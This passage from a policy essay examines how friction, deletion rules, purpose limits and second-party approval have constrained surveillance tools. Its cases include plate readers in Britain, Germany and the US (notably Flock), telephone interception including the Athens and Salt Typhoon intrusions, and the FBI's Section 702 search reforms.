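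Parliament never passed an act to set up or limit the system. Police run it under general powers, data protection law and national standards that they helped to write. Those standards first allowed police to keep reads for two years and now allow one, but the change did not shrink the store much because the number of daily reads was growing. The standards also require a more serious investigation and a more senior officer's approval to search older reads, which is a sensible form of friction on use.

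The police have also gained access to cameras that other bodies installed for other purposes. London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, installed plate readers to check who had paid. At first the police had to request records case by case. In July 2007, weeks after terrorists left two car bombs in central London, the home secretary signed a certificate that exempted this data sharing from parts of the Data Protection Act. The Metropolitan Police could then receive the whole feed in real time, but only for national security.

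Boris Johnson, mayor until 2016, lifted that restriction by letting the police use the feed for ordinary crime as well. In 2022 his successor, Sadiq Khan, added the cameras that enforce a charge on polluting vehicles, which cover a much larger part of the city. Each step took one politician's decision and built on the step before. The police could argue every time that they already had most of the data. Once they receive a live copy, it hardly matters how quickly the transport authority deletes its own.

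A regulator did stop one expansion. Hertfordshire police had placed seven cameras around Royston, a town of about 15,000 people, so that nobody could drive in or out without being recorded. Campaign groups complained, and in July 2013 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, found the scheme unlawful and excessive. The force had not properly assessed the scheme's effect on privacy, and the Commissioner ordered it to stop unless it could justify the cameras.

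The Royston ruling required police to do some paperwork before placing cameras, which probably discouraged the least defensible schemes. But it concerned one town, and the Commissioner did not rule that keeping non-matches was itself excessive. The national system later grew several times over.

### Germany's ban on other uses of toll data

Germany has a camera network much like London's, and for twenty years its police failed to gain access to it. Since January 2005 lorries have paid a toll on German motorways. Cameras on gantries photograph the plates of passing vehicles to catch lorries that have not paid, and the system deletes the pictures of vehicles that owe nothing.

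The toll law first included an ordinary purpose limitation, which restricted the data to toll collection. In 2003, before the toll had started, a local court in Gummersbach ruled that investigators could demand the data anyway under the general rules of criminal procedure. Parliament closed this gap in 2004 by adding a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize toll data under any other law, so even a prosecutor with a warrant cannot obtain the data.

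Several politicians have tried to lift the ban, usually after a serious crime. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, proposed it in late 2005, after a lorry driver killed a car-park attendant. Hans-Peter Friedrich, a later interior minister, proposed it again during coalition talks in 2013 and met immediate opposition. The case for lifting the ban was strongest in 2017, when police arrested a lorry driver for murdering a jogger in Endingen, in south-west Germany. Toll records from Austria had helped to identify him. The justice minister of Baden-Württemberg asked why German investigators could use Austrian toll data but not their own.

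It is hard to argue that the data would be useless. The case for the ban is that exceptions would extend beyond murder cases, and London's experience gives some support for that. The German parliament kept the ban when it replaced the toll law in 2011, and the ban was still in the statute in 2025.

Police could still investigate serious crimes under the ban. Between 2008 and 2013, somebody fired hundreds of shots at lorries on German motorways. Federal police could not use the toll gantries, so they put up their own plate readers on several stretches of road, compared the reads with the places where shots had hit vehicles, and caught the gunman, a lorry driver. This took far more work than a routine search of toll records would have, but police did it because the case was important enough. The surveillance was also much narrower, with a limited number of cameras and a specific crime to solve.

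### The German court and the non-matches

German police can also run their own plate readers under state and federal laws, and the Federal Constitutional Court has twice considered what should happen to scans that find no match. In March 2008 it struck down the laws of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, which did not say clearly enough what the police could use the readers for. The court also said that a scan does not interfere with a driver's rights if the computer checks the plate at once, finds no match and immediately deletes the record without a trace.

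This gave the states a strong reason to build immediate deletion into their systems, but it also let police scan any number of cars without having to justify it to the drivers. In December 2018, in a case from Bavaria, the court reversed its position and held that the check itself interferes with the rights of everyone scanned, even if the record is deleted a moment later. It reasoned that the police have subjected all those drivers to a search, and that people should be able to travel without the state checking on them. Police may still scan plates, but they need a sufficiently weighty reason.

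The second ruling addresses a problem that deleting records does not solve. If only stored reads counted, police could put cameras on every road in the country and add any names they liked to the hotlist.

Police in Brandenburg meanwhile kept the non-matches by using a recording mode on their motorway cameras that stored every plate. They did this under orders that prosecutors had obtained to observe particular suspects. The public learned of it in 2019, when police looking for a missing Berlin teenager disclosed that the cameras had recorded the family's car. A regional court later found the recording unlawful. Requiring an order was meant to add friction, but a single order was enough to record every passing car, and because the orders overlapped, the recording hardly ever stopped.

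In 2021 the federal parliament gave investigators a new power to scan plates for a limited time and in a limited area, but required them to delete non-matches immediately. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to let police use the recording mode in criminal investigations. That would be a large change, which Germany would make openly, through legislation that the Constitutional Court can review.

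The same dispute has reached Germany's neighbours. *Automatisierte Fahrzeugfahndung*, a report in the Liechtenstein newspaper Vaterland, describes how the government there is rewriting its plate-scanning bill after Switzerland's Federal Court ruled that police may not store non-matches.

### Three minutes in New Hampshire

New Hampshire allows police to use plate readers, but a 2016 law requires them to purge each read within three minutes so that nobody can recover it, and bars them from recording or transmitting it elsewhere. The law makes exceptions for reads that led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or that identified a vehicle in an alert for a missing or wanted person.

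Three minutes is long enough to check a plate and send a car after it, so police can still find a stolen vehicle. But they can't find out where the vehicle was yesterday, or tell a federal agency that asks. If a future legislature repealed the law, police would gain only the reads collected after the repeal. Like the destruction of DNA samples in Britain, deleting the reads creates an incapacity, which rules out a whole class of new uses without anyone having to list them.

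The law hampers investigations that start late. If a witness reports an hour after a robbery that a blue van left the scene, police will already have deleted every read of that van. They can reasonably object that this protects the robber along with everybody else. The law also does not govern the hotlist, which is left to other rules, and deleting police reads does not stop an agency from buying location data from a commercial broker.

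### Flock's nationwide search

Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, first sold plate readers to neighbourhood associations that wanted to catch thieves. It now runs more than 120,000 readers, according to *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (Marlow, 2026), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). About 7,000 law enforcement agencies in 49 states have contracts with the company.

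Police can search number-plate records from local camera systems nationwide. A department that lets other agencies search its records can search theirs in return. This arrangement appeals to detectives whose suspects have left town, and it becomes more attractive as more departments join. It also removes the friction of having to telephone another force and explain why you want its records.

Instead of that telephone call, Flock asked officers to type a reason for each search, as FBI staff later had to do for some searches of intercepted messages. The company stored the reasons in an audit log. In May 2025, reporters at 404 Media obtained one such log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches possibly connected to immigration enforcement. Officers had entered reasons such as "ICE", the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

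ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but local officers ran searches for it, as Stanley (2025) describes in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, another ACLU analysis. The ACLU had already reported in 2019 that ICE was asking friendly officers to search a database run by Flock's competitor Motorola. An access rule that lists approved agencies does little to prevent this, because the officer running the search is an approved user.

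Local promises and state laws did not prevent it either. Police in Evanston, Illinois, found that at least seven searches for ICE had reached the city's data despite a state law against sharing it, and they cut off access from other states. Richmond, Virginia, had agreed to share data with the federal agency that investigates firearms offences, then learned that the agency was running immigration searches. Flock also had pilot programmes with two branches of the Department of Homeland Security. It acknowledged and paused them in August 2025, after local customers complained that they had not known about them.

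The same month that the immigration searches came to light, reporters found that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The reason logged for the search mentioned the abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she was bleeding to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital, and Flock gave the same defence. Records that emerged later showed that the deputies had opened a death investigation concerning the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. Some of the cameras searched were in states where abortion is legal, and residents there had paid for them to fight local crime.

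Requiring officers to enter a reason didn't stop either kind of search, but it did let the public learn about them. An officer who typed "ICE" presumably saw nothing wrong with the search and so wasn't trying to hide it. The log is therefore a good record of uses that officers considered normal, but a poor one of uses they knew to be improper.

In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter that checked the reasons officers entered and blocked searches that a state's law forbids, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. Marlow reports that officers soon learned to enter "investigation", or even "hehehe", and the system accepted it. Flock replaced the text box with a menu, but officers can still choose a permitted reason that isn't true. Such a filter may even make things worse, because it gives officers an incentive to stop writing honest descriptions, which were the main benefit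 of the log.

Flock has long argued that its customers should make such choices. When Vice News asked whether police could use Flock for immigration enforcement, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said yes, where it was legal, and that the company "would not be in a position to stop them". Stanley, who had quoted this answer in a 2022 paper, objects that a town cannot really make this choice once thousands of other agencies can search its data.

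### Why a town cannot audit its own cameras

Bluffton, a town in South Carolina, has about fifty plate readers, and its police credit the system with helping to resolve 52 incidents, 38 of them by arrest. Civilians audit officers' searches every quarter, and software flags unusual patterns to supervisors. But *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, points out that these checks cover only searches by Bluffton's own officers.

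The site analysed five months of logs from a rural county in North Carolina to show how much that leaves out. A total of 4,129 local and outside agencies had run 6,389,309 searches that reached the county's cameras. The FBI ran 92,716 of these, and the police in Houston, more than 1,200 miles away, ran 327,222. An auditor who spent one minute on each search would need more than fifty working years to review them all.

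These totals need careful interpretation because very few of those officers were interested in that county. In a sample of 300,000 searches, 84.4% covered more than a thousand camera networks at once, and none covered only one, so a single search by a detective in Houston appears in the logs of thousands of towns. The same caution applies to the total for Syracuse, New York, where councillors learned that police around the country had searched the city's data 4.4 million times.

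This is the batch problem described earlier, in which one typed reason covers many networks. If an officer takes fifteen seconds to type a reason for searching a thousand networks, that comes to 0.015 seconds per network. The officer has no incentive to leave any out, and limiting the search to the three nearest counties would take more effort than searching every network.

Even an auditor with unlimited time couldn't verify the reason for a search. The log lists the searching agency and its stated reason, but the case file that would confirm the reason is in Houston. A town has no right to see that file and can't discipline the officer. On its own, it can only block the entire agency, and it then has to justify to its own detectives the risk of losing access in return.

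Audits also check accounts, which do not always show who is using them. In August 2026 the police in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees over misuse of Flock. In one case an officer's husband, a federal immigration agent, had used her account for almost a thousand searches across six states. The software recorded these as searches by the Savannah police, and any outside town reading its log would have seen them that way.

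### The controls of August 2026

By then Flock's main problem was stalking by police officers. The *Washington Post* reported in early August 2026 that officers had been accused of misusing the network in 46 cases, many of which involved tracking current or former partners. Langley apologised, and on 13 August the company announced stricter controls in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*.

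Flock cut its default retention period for plate reads from thirty days to seven, but agencies can choose to keep them longer. The people who can change this default are the ones who want the data, so it may hold less well than GEDmatch's, where most users never opted in to police searches. Flock says that roughly 90% of searches already happen within a week of the read, so the new default would delete most stored reads while leaving most searches unaffected. It would prevent someone from reconstructing a month of a person's movements, but it wouldn't hinder an officer who wants to know where a former girlfriend is tonight.

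An exception called Evidence Mode also preserves data when a search is tied to a case number. Marlow considers the shorter period a possible step forward but warns that its value depends on how Evidence Mode works. The exception is narrow if it preserves only the reads that police identify as evidence, but if it preserves every read that a search returns, a nationwide search could save the movements of many people whom nobody suspects.

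Other controls add friction on use. AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026) lists them and says that customers must adopt them by 1 January 2027:

- Officers must enter a code from their department's own records that ties the search to a case. They can override this in an emergency, but the system flags the override for review.
- Software looks for abnormal search behaviour and locks the user out until the department has reviewed it.
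- Each agency can choose which types of offence outsiders may search its data for. A city could allow searches about murder and block those about immigration.

The case code is potentially the best of these because a valid code requires a case, which a supervisor can look up, whereas anyone can type "investigation". It will work much better if Flock's software checks the code against the department's records instead of accepting any plausible string. Even then, an officer could enter the number of an unrelated case. The choice of offence types has the same weakness as the earlier menu, since it relies on the outside officer to describe the search truthfully.

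Critics doubted that any of this went far enough. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over plate readers, called it "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for, when he believes judges should. Chuck Wexler, who runs a police research group, thought a balance between privacy and crime-fighting was possible but more likely to come from departments' own policies than from Flock. Police and Flock point to missing people found and violent suspects caught, and these benefits are real even though the company chooses which stories to tell.

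### What has happened since

The deadline for adopting the controls has not yet passed, so the evidence about them is mostly individual cases. Later in August 2026, police in Shively, Kentucky, arrested one of their own officers. Investigators told the local broadcaster WDRB that an automated audit had uncovered more than 2,000 unauthorised searches involving the mother of his child (Katko, *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches*). The audit found him, but a control that locked users out promptly should have stopped the searches long before they reached 2,000.

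In Atlanta, the mayor ordered an audit of police searches in 2026. Abusaid (2026) reports in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* that it flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07%, for further review. The city stressed that a flagged search was not necessarily a violation. This was the city's own audit, not a test of Flock's new software, and the low number is hard to interpret because the audit may have missed improper searches. Marlow makes the same point about Flock's claim that arrests prove its tools work, since nobody knows whether they catch 95% of offenders or 5%. If all 79 flagged searches were improper, Atlanta had about 83 improper searches if the audit caught 95% of them, and about 1,580 if it caught 5%.

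Atlanta's police also restricted outside agencies' access and now require them to send related requests through designated Atlanta officers, which may matter more than the audit. This brings back something like the old telephone call, because a person in Atlanta has to spend time on each request and can refuse it. Outsiders can no longer include the city in a nationwide search without thinking about it.

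Meanwhile, more than fifty agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, by one campaign group's count. The city council of Columbus, Ohio, decided to let its contract expire on 25 December (DeFlock The USA, 2026, *Surveillance Daily*). On 2 December Flock said it would lay off 28% of its staff, or more than 350 people (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). The company blamed slower growth (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). In a message, its founders called the year their "most challenging" but said that they hear thanks from victims of crime every day (Gibbs, 2026, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*).

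An expiring contract works much like a sunset clause. Few national surveillance powers are as easy to end as Columbus's use of plate readers. The cameras would go unless somebody renewed the agreement, so councillors did not have to pass a law against them.

### Which limits held

Immediate deletion has done the most to prevent new uses of old data. Any expansion then has to start with collecting new data, which takes time and can attract notice. But immediate deletion has not stopped police from adding cameras or lengthening hotlists, and they may quietly switch it off if the equipment has a recording mode, as happened in Brandenburg. A camera that cannot store non-matches would be safer than one with such a mode.

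Purpose limitation produced opposite results in London and Germany, although both camera networks were built to charge drivers. In London a minister could sign an exemption, and the police had access to the camera feed within four and a half years of the start of charging. In Germany only parliament could lift the ban, and three well-publicised attempts to do so failed. Germany also has a more cautious political culture around surveillance, so the wording of its toll law doesn't fully explain why the ban survived. But the Gummersbach ruling shows that the wording mattered, because the ordinary version of the rule failed in the first court that tested it.

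Requiring officers to give a reason for each search did not noticeably slow Flock's expansion to new purposes or new users. Entering a reason took a few seconds, and the agency that ran the search also judged the reason. But the logged reasons were useful as evidence. Reporters used them to find the immigration and abortion searches, and councillors used them to question their police chiefs. Much of the backlash of 2025 and 2026 began with those logs. This benefit depended on public records laws and on officers writing down what they were doing, and it came after the searches had taken place.

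## Requiring a second party to act: telephone interception

Investigators who want to listen to a phone call generally need a judge to permit it and a phone company to carry it out, whereas a police department that searches number-plate records usually decides for itself whether its reason is good enough. Neither the judge nor the company has the investigators' motive to skip steps, so interception is a good test of friction that depends on a second party. It also shows what can happen when someone gains access to the equipment without going through either of them.

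### From the court order to the police line

A mobile phone turns speech into digital data and sends it to a nearby base station, which passes it to a switch, a large computer that connects one line to another. In the mobile networks of the mid-2000s, encryption protected the radio link but not the call's journey through the company's core network, so the switch was a convenient place to listen. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain how a lawful tap worked on a switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson:

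1. An investigator obtains a warrant from a court and presents it to the phone company.
2. A company employee enters the phone number in a management program, which keeps a list of requested taps.
3. The switch adds the number to its own list of active taps and copies the phone's conversations into a second data stream.
4. The switch sends the copy to a phone line that the police use.

The two lists are a safeguard because an auditor can compare them. If a tap is active in the switch but nobody requested it in the management program, someone has probably started it without permission.

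### Thirty days at a time

In the United States, the Wiretap Act of 1968 governs interception in criminal cases. Federal and state laws limit an order to 30 days, after which a judge has to approve each extension. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The longest federal wiretap, in a Californian drugs case, ran for 330 days on one order and ten extensions, so a judge had to approve it eleven times.

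This friction increases with the length of a wiretap but not with the number of messages collected. A state wiretap in Massachusetts collected 315,815 messages in 98 days. If each approval lasts 30 days, a wiretap of that length requires four decisions by a judge, or about one for every 79,000 messages.

Wiretaps are also still expensive. The 804 for which the courts had cost figures in 2025 averaged $92,963. Installed wiretaps ran for an average of 47 days, which suggests a cost of about $2,000 a day. At Bankston and Soltani's rates, following a suspect with five cars costs $6,600 a day, and using a GPS device for four weeks costs less than $9 a day. The wiretap figure includes the cost of monitoring the calls, which probably makes up much of the total. Software that transcribes and summarises conversations could therefore remove much of this friction without any change in the law.

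It is less clear how many wiretaps the judges themselves prevent. They authorised 4,148 in 2015 and reported no denials, according to official figures quoted by The Washington Times (2016). That record is consistent with judges approving whatever they receive. It could also mean that the work of applying deters investigators with weak cases, but Britain's Biometrics Commissioners, who also deal with a small number of carefully prepared applications, refused about one in six.

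### Why the number of wiretaps fell

American judges now authorise less than half as many wiretaps as they did in 2015.

| Authorised wiretaps | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,148 | 1,735 | −58% |
| By federal judges | 1,403 | 873 | −38% |
| By state judges | 2,745 | 862 | −69% |
| Narcotics as the most serious offence | 3,292 | 887 | −73% |
| Any other offence | 856 | 848 | −1% |

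Nearly all of the decline was in drug cases. Some of it may come from how prosecutors label offences, since "other offenses" in 2025 includes some drug offences. Still, wiretaps didn't spread noticeably to other kinds of crime over the decade.

Causes other than the friction better explain the fall. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, and said it had cleared a backlog in 2024. Its decrease of 741 was larger than the national decrease of 562. The Department of Homeland Security's investigations office fell from 133 wiretaps to 23, which it attributed partly to government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses. Encryption has also made wiretaps less useful. In 2025 it left officials unable to read messages in 486 cases, or 28% of the total.

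Fewer wiretaps do not necessarily mean less surveillance, either. Courts have read the Wiretap Act as covering only communications intercepted in transit, so investigators can obtain a stored copy of the same message under other rules. If investigators have worked around the Act by moving from live calls to stored messages, the change would not appear in the annual wiretap reports. The reports also leave out taps made with one party's consent and intelligence surveillance, such as the interceptions behind the FBI searches in the next section.

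The reports do have one feature worth copying, which is that judges and prosecutors file separately. Judges must report each order by 31 January and prosecutors by 31 March, and the courts' administrative office reports to Congress by 30 June (U.S. Courts, *2025 Wiretap Report*, 2026). The judges' reports therefore reveal when a prosecutor has not filed. Prosecutors' reports were missing for 329 wiretaps (19%) in 2025 and, by U.S. Courts' count, 558 (24%) in 2024. Some prosecutors may have delayed to protect continuing investigations. In Flock's search logs, by contrast, the only explanation of a search comes from the officer who ran it, so there is no second account to compare it with.

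### The employee who has to act

By the early 1990s, rapid changes in telephone technology threatened the government's ability to intercept calls. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which obliges phone companies, or carriers, to build interception into their networks. The carrier must be able to:

- intercept a particular subscriber's communications;
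- provide the call-identifying information that is reasonably available to it;
- deliver both to the government;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and keeping the surveillance itself confidential.

Law enforcement agencies may not dictate how a carrier designs its equipment, and a carrier that follows published industry standards complies with the law. But carriers can no longer choose a network that is impossible to tap. Congress thus removed an accidental safeguard, though the same Act also created a deliberate one.

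Section 105 of CALEA allows an interception in a carrier's switching premises to start only under a court order or other lawful authority, and only "with the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier" (U.S. Code, *Systems security and integrity*). *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, requires each carrier to put a senior officer or employee in charge of these interceptions. The carrier's staff need both legal authorisation and the carrier's own authorisation to start one.

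The carrier's employee checks that a court order exists but has no reason to reconsider whether the judge should have granted it. This check is a small burden for a single wiretap. It matters more as protection against investigators who have no order, or who want thousands of taps at once, because they cannot start the taps themselves and would have to involve the carrier. It is hard to know how often this has prevented abuse, because the annual reports count the orders that judges approved and omit requests that carriers refused for lack of an order.

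### Extending the law to the internet

CALEA applies to "telecommunications carriers", but the FCC can extend that term to other companies. It must find that a company's service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service and that covering the company is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC extended the term to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone system and to broadband companies that run their own networks. The FCC gave them 18 months to comply, and asked for more information about small and rural providers and about networks for education and research. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2006.

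A lot depended on what "a substantial portion" meant. One reading, set out in the Federal Register (2005), was any part of what an individual subscriber used to do over an ordinary phone line, so a new service could qualify long before most people had given up ordinary phone lines.

The change was reasonable, since a suspect could otherwise avoid a wiretap by switching to internet calls. The purpose and the required orders stayed the same, but the tool reached many more communications without a new act of Congress, much as a regulation later extended DNA collection to immigration detainees. The friction on the change was a public rulemaking and a court challenge, and the extension survived both. A designer who wants a legislature to decide on each extension should not let the regulator redefine who is covered.

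### Athens, 2004–05

In early 2003, an upgrade from Ericsson added a call-copying function to the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. Vodafone had not bought the optional program for managing taps, so its switches could perform step 3 of a lawful tap, but it lacked the software for step 2.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of Vodafone's exchanges, and added a fourth in October. Prevelakis and Spinellis report that the software altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in an exchange and started taps directly. It sent copies of the calls to fourteen other mobile phones that the intruders had registered. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy.

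The software was well hidden. It kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory and apparently left itself out of the list of running programs. An intruder could turn off the transaction log by typing a harmless command followed by six spaces.

Vodafone discovered the tapping by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from arriving and triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson's investigators then found the tapped numbers in routine copies of the switch's memory. Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, which probably warned the intruders and deprived the police of a chance to locate their phones.

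Much of the other evidence was already gone or soon disappeared. The exchanges kept transaction logs for only five days because billing data took up the space. An upgrade later erased the access records of two servers, and Vodafone destroyed one exchange's visitors' books when their six-month retention period ended. Short retention protects drivers from number-plate searches, but here it helped the intruders by removing evidence of what they had done. A designer should therefore set separate retention periods for the data a tool collects and for the record of who used it.

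The Greek authorities fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

The missing management program might not have prevented this. It would have given auditors a list of requested taps to compare with the switch's official register, but the intruders had kept their numbers out of that register, so the two lists could still have matched. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software, because an audit is unreliable if its evidence comes from the compromised machine.

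The intruders also faced friction. Investigators reconstructed about 6,500 lines of their code, written for a type of switch that few people know how to program. But most of that effort came at the start. Once the software was running, the intruders could add another phone by updating a list, whereas police who followed the procedure needed a new order and an employee's help every time.

According to Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both concluded that built-in interception attracts abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and process.

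### Salt Typhoon

American networks suffered a much larger intrusion. In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into several carriers. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports at least eight, and Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

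The campaign had begun in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 the FBI believed it had affected hundreds of US companies, as well as organisations in more than 80 countries. The hackers had obtained more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump.

Defense One (2025) reported that the hackers had also breached several carriers' "lawful intercept" systems, which were built for the police and hold requests to tap suspected criminals and spies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had confirmed that hackers copied information covered by court-ordered requests. A list of the people under surveillance may be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than their conversations, because it shows which of its agents the Americans have found.

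The hackers may have used the police's own tapping function to listen to politicians, as the intruders in Athens did, but this is less certain. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) connects the two, while the official statement lists the compromised communications and the copied police requests separately. The hackers got into the networks through publicly known security flaws, some dating from 2018, that many carriers had never patched. Section 105 could not help, because a rule about what an employee must do before starting a wiretap doesn't stop someone who enters through an unpatched router.

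Secrecy may have made the problem worse. A report commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, but the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. He may be right, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling system in which the report had identified a weakness. One of them said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance.

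The risk remains. In August 2026 a congressional inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government's own copy of surveillance data has also proved vulnerable. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity in a system holding records of whom its targets had contacted, and it later found that the targets' phone numbers had been exposed. The intruders got in through a third party. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", and Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) says the bureau uses the networks to manage wiretaps. News outlets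 reported a suspected Chinese connection, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

A register of AI training runs or chip locations would be a similarly attractive target. If its designer puts all the friction into the search form, anyone who copies the underlying database avoids it. Deleting old entries would at least limit what a thief could take.

### Who has to secure the switch

After Salt Typhoon, the FCC tried to use section 105 to defend against outsiders. In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, it ruled that the section obliges carriers to protect their networks from all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring more than one proof of identity at login and fixing known flaws.

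The FCC's new majority rescinded the ruling that November. It argued that section 105 covers only interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling had extended to the whole network. It also objected that the FCC had consulted nobody and adopted no enforceable rules. The majority preferred voluntary cooperation, and pointed out that carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster and review who had access to their systems.

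In her dissent, published by the FCC, Commissioner Anna Gomez argued that carriers cannot "ensure" that every interception is lawful unless they secure their systems. She also said that her colleagues had declined her proposal to refine the requirements through a bipartisan rulemaking.

The majority had a fair point about procedure, since the 2005 extension went through a public rulemaking and the January ruling did not. The result is still lopsided, because the FCC read CALEA broadly in deciding which companies must make their networks tappable and narrowly in deciding how well they must guard them. Congress could have avoided this by stating the duty to secure the interception system as explicitly as the duty to build it.

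## Making each search cost effort: FBI searches of foreign intelligence data

American police need a judge's order to tap a phone, but the FBI does not need one to search messages the government has already intercepted. Between 2019 and 2024, under pressure from a court and from Congress, the FBI steadily increased the work required to make these searches. Searches about Americans fell from hundreds of thousands a year to a few thousand. Few surveillance systems have such a detailed record of how friction affects use, but it is still hard to tell which changes worked and whether they stopped the right searches.

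### How Americans' messages get into the database

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and which lapsed in June 2026, let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Instead, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the programme's general procedures every year. American communications companies had to hand over the messages. Officials could not target Americans, a term that here includes permanent residents and some companies and groups.

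Foreigners communicate with Americans, so Americans' emails and calls ended up in the same databases. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI received messages only for targets relevant to its own open national security investigations. These were about 3% of the total, which is still more than 10,000 targets, plus everyone who corresponded with them.

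FBI staff searched these messages by typing in a name, phone number or email address. They had to be looking for foreign intelligence and have specific facts suggesting that the search would find some. They also had to design the search to avoid returning a lot of other material. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes, which no other agency could do. Critics call searches about Americans "backdoor searches", because the FBI would need a court's permission to collect those Americans' messages directly.

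### Lists of names and accidental searches

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. In the programme's first years, the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers check the FBI's searches, found no significant problems. From about 2016 it found more and more improper searches, often because staff misunderstood the rules. Some staff ran whole lists of people through the database to see if anything incriminating came up. A tool called a batch job let them do this with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

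In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It pointed out that three other intelligence agencies, unlike the FBI, already required staff to explain in writing why a search about an American was likely to find foreign intelligence.

The violations continued after the first reforms. In 2020 and 2021 the division reported improper searches for information about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This was mission creep because the government had collected the messages to learn about foreigners, but staff used them to check on Americans involved in domestic politics.

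Staff ran many other searches of intercepted messages without intending to or knowing that they had. The FBI's systems could search several databases at once, and they included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI had set them up this way so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat.

### The changes in order

The first change came in 2019, when the software began prompting users to say whether each search term concerned an American. If a user said yes, it hid the contents of any messages it found until the user gave a reason. Users could choose a reason from a menu, such as the person being the subject of an investigation. In September 2021 the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI then replaced the menu with a text box. Flock later made the opposite change to its number-plate searches.

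The text box was the last of three changes in 2021. In June and August, the FBI changed its two main search systems to exclude Section 702 data unless users chose to include it. From June, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. From the autumn, users had to type the specific facts supporting a search about an American into the text box before they could see the results.

In March 2022 the FBI began requiring its deputy director's approval for the most sensitive searches, such as those about politicians and journalists. In June 2023 it introduced penalties for negligent searches. Employees lost access after a first offence until they had retrained, and could lose it permanently after a third. That September, the FBI began requiring users to type their reasons before a search ran and lawyers to approve every batch of searches, whatever its size.

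Congress went further in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, except in an emergency that threatened someone's life or safety. The FBI decided to let only lawyers give this approval. The Act also required the Justice Department to check every such search afterwards, and it banned most searches that sought only evidence of a crime. The FBI built this purpose limitation into the software by blocking any search that a user labelled as having that purpose.

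None of this stopped the programme itself from growing. The same Act let the government use Section 702 against international drug trafficking, and the court approved the new category in April 2025 after rejecting a first application. The number of targets rose by half between 2021 and 2025. The FBI generally can't receive the drug-related messages, but the expansion shows that making a tool harder to use does little to restrain a legislature that wants to widen the tool's scope.

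### A fall of 96%, or of 86%

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | Change from previous year | New friction during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
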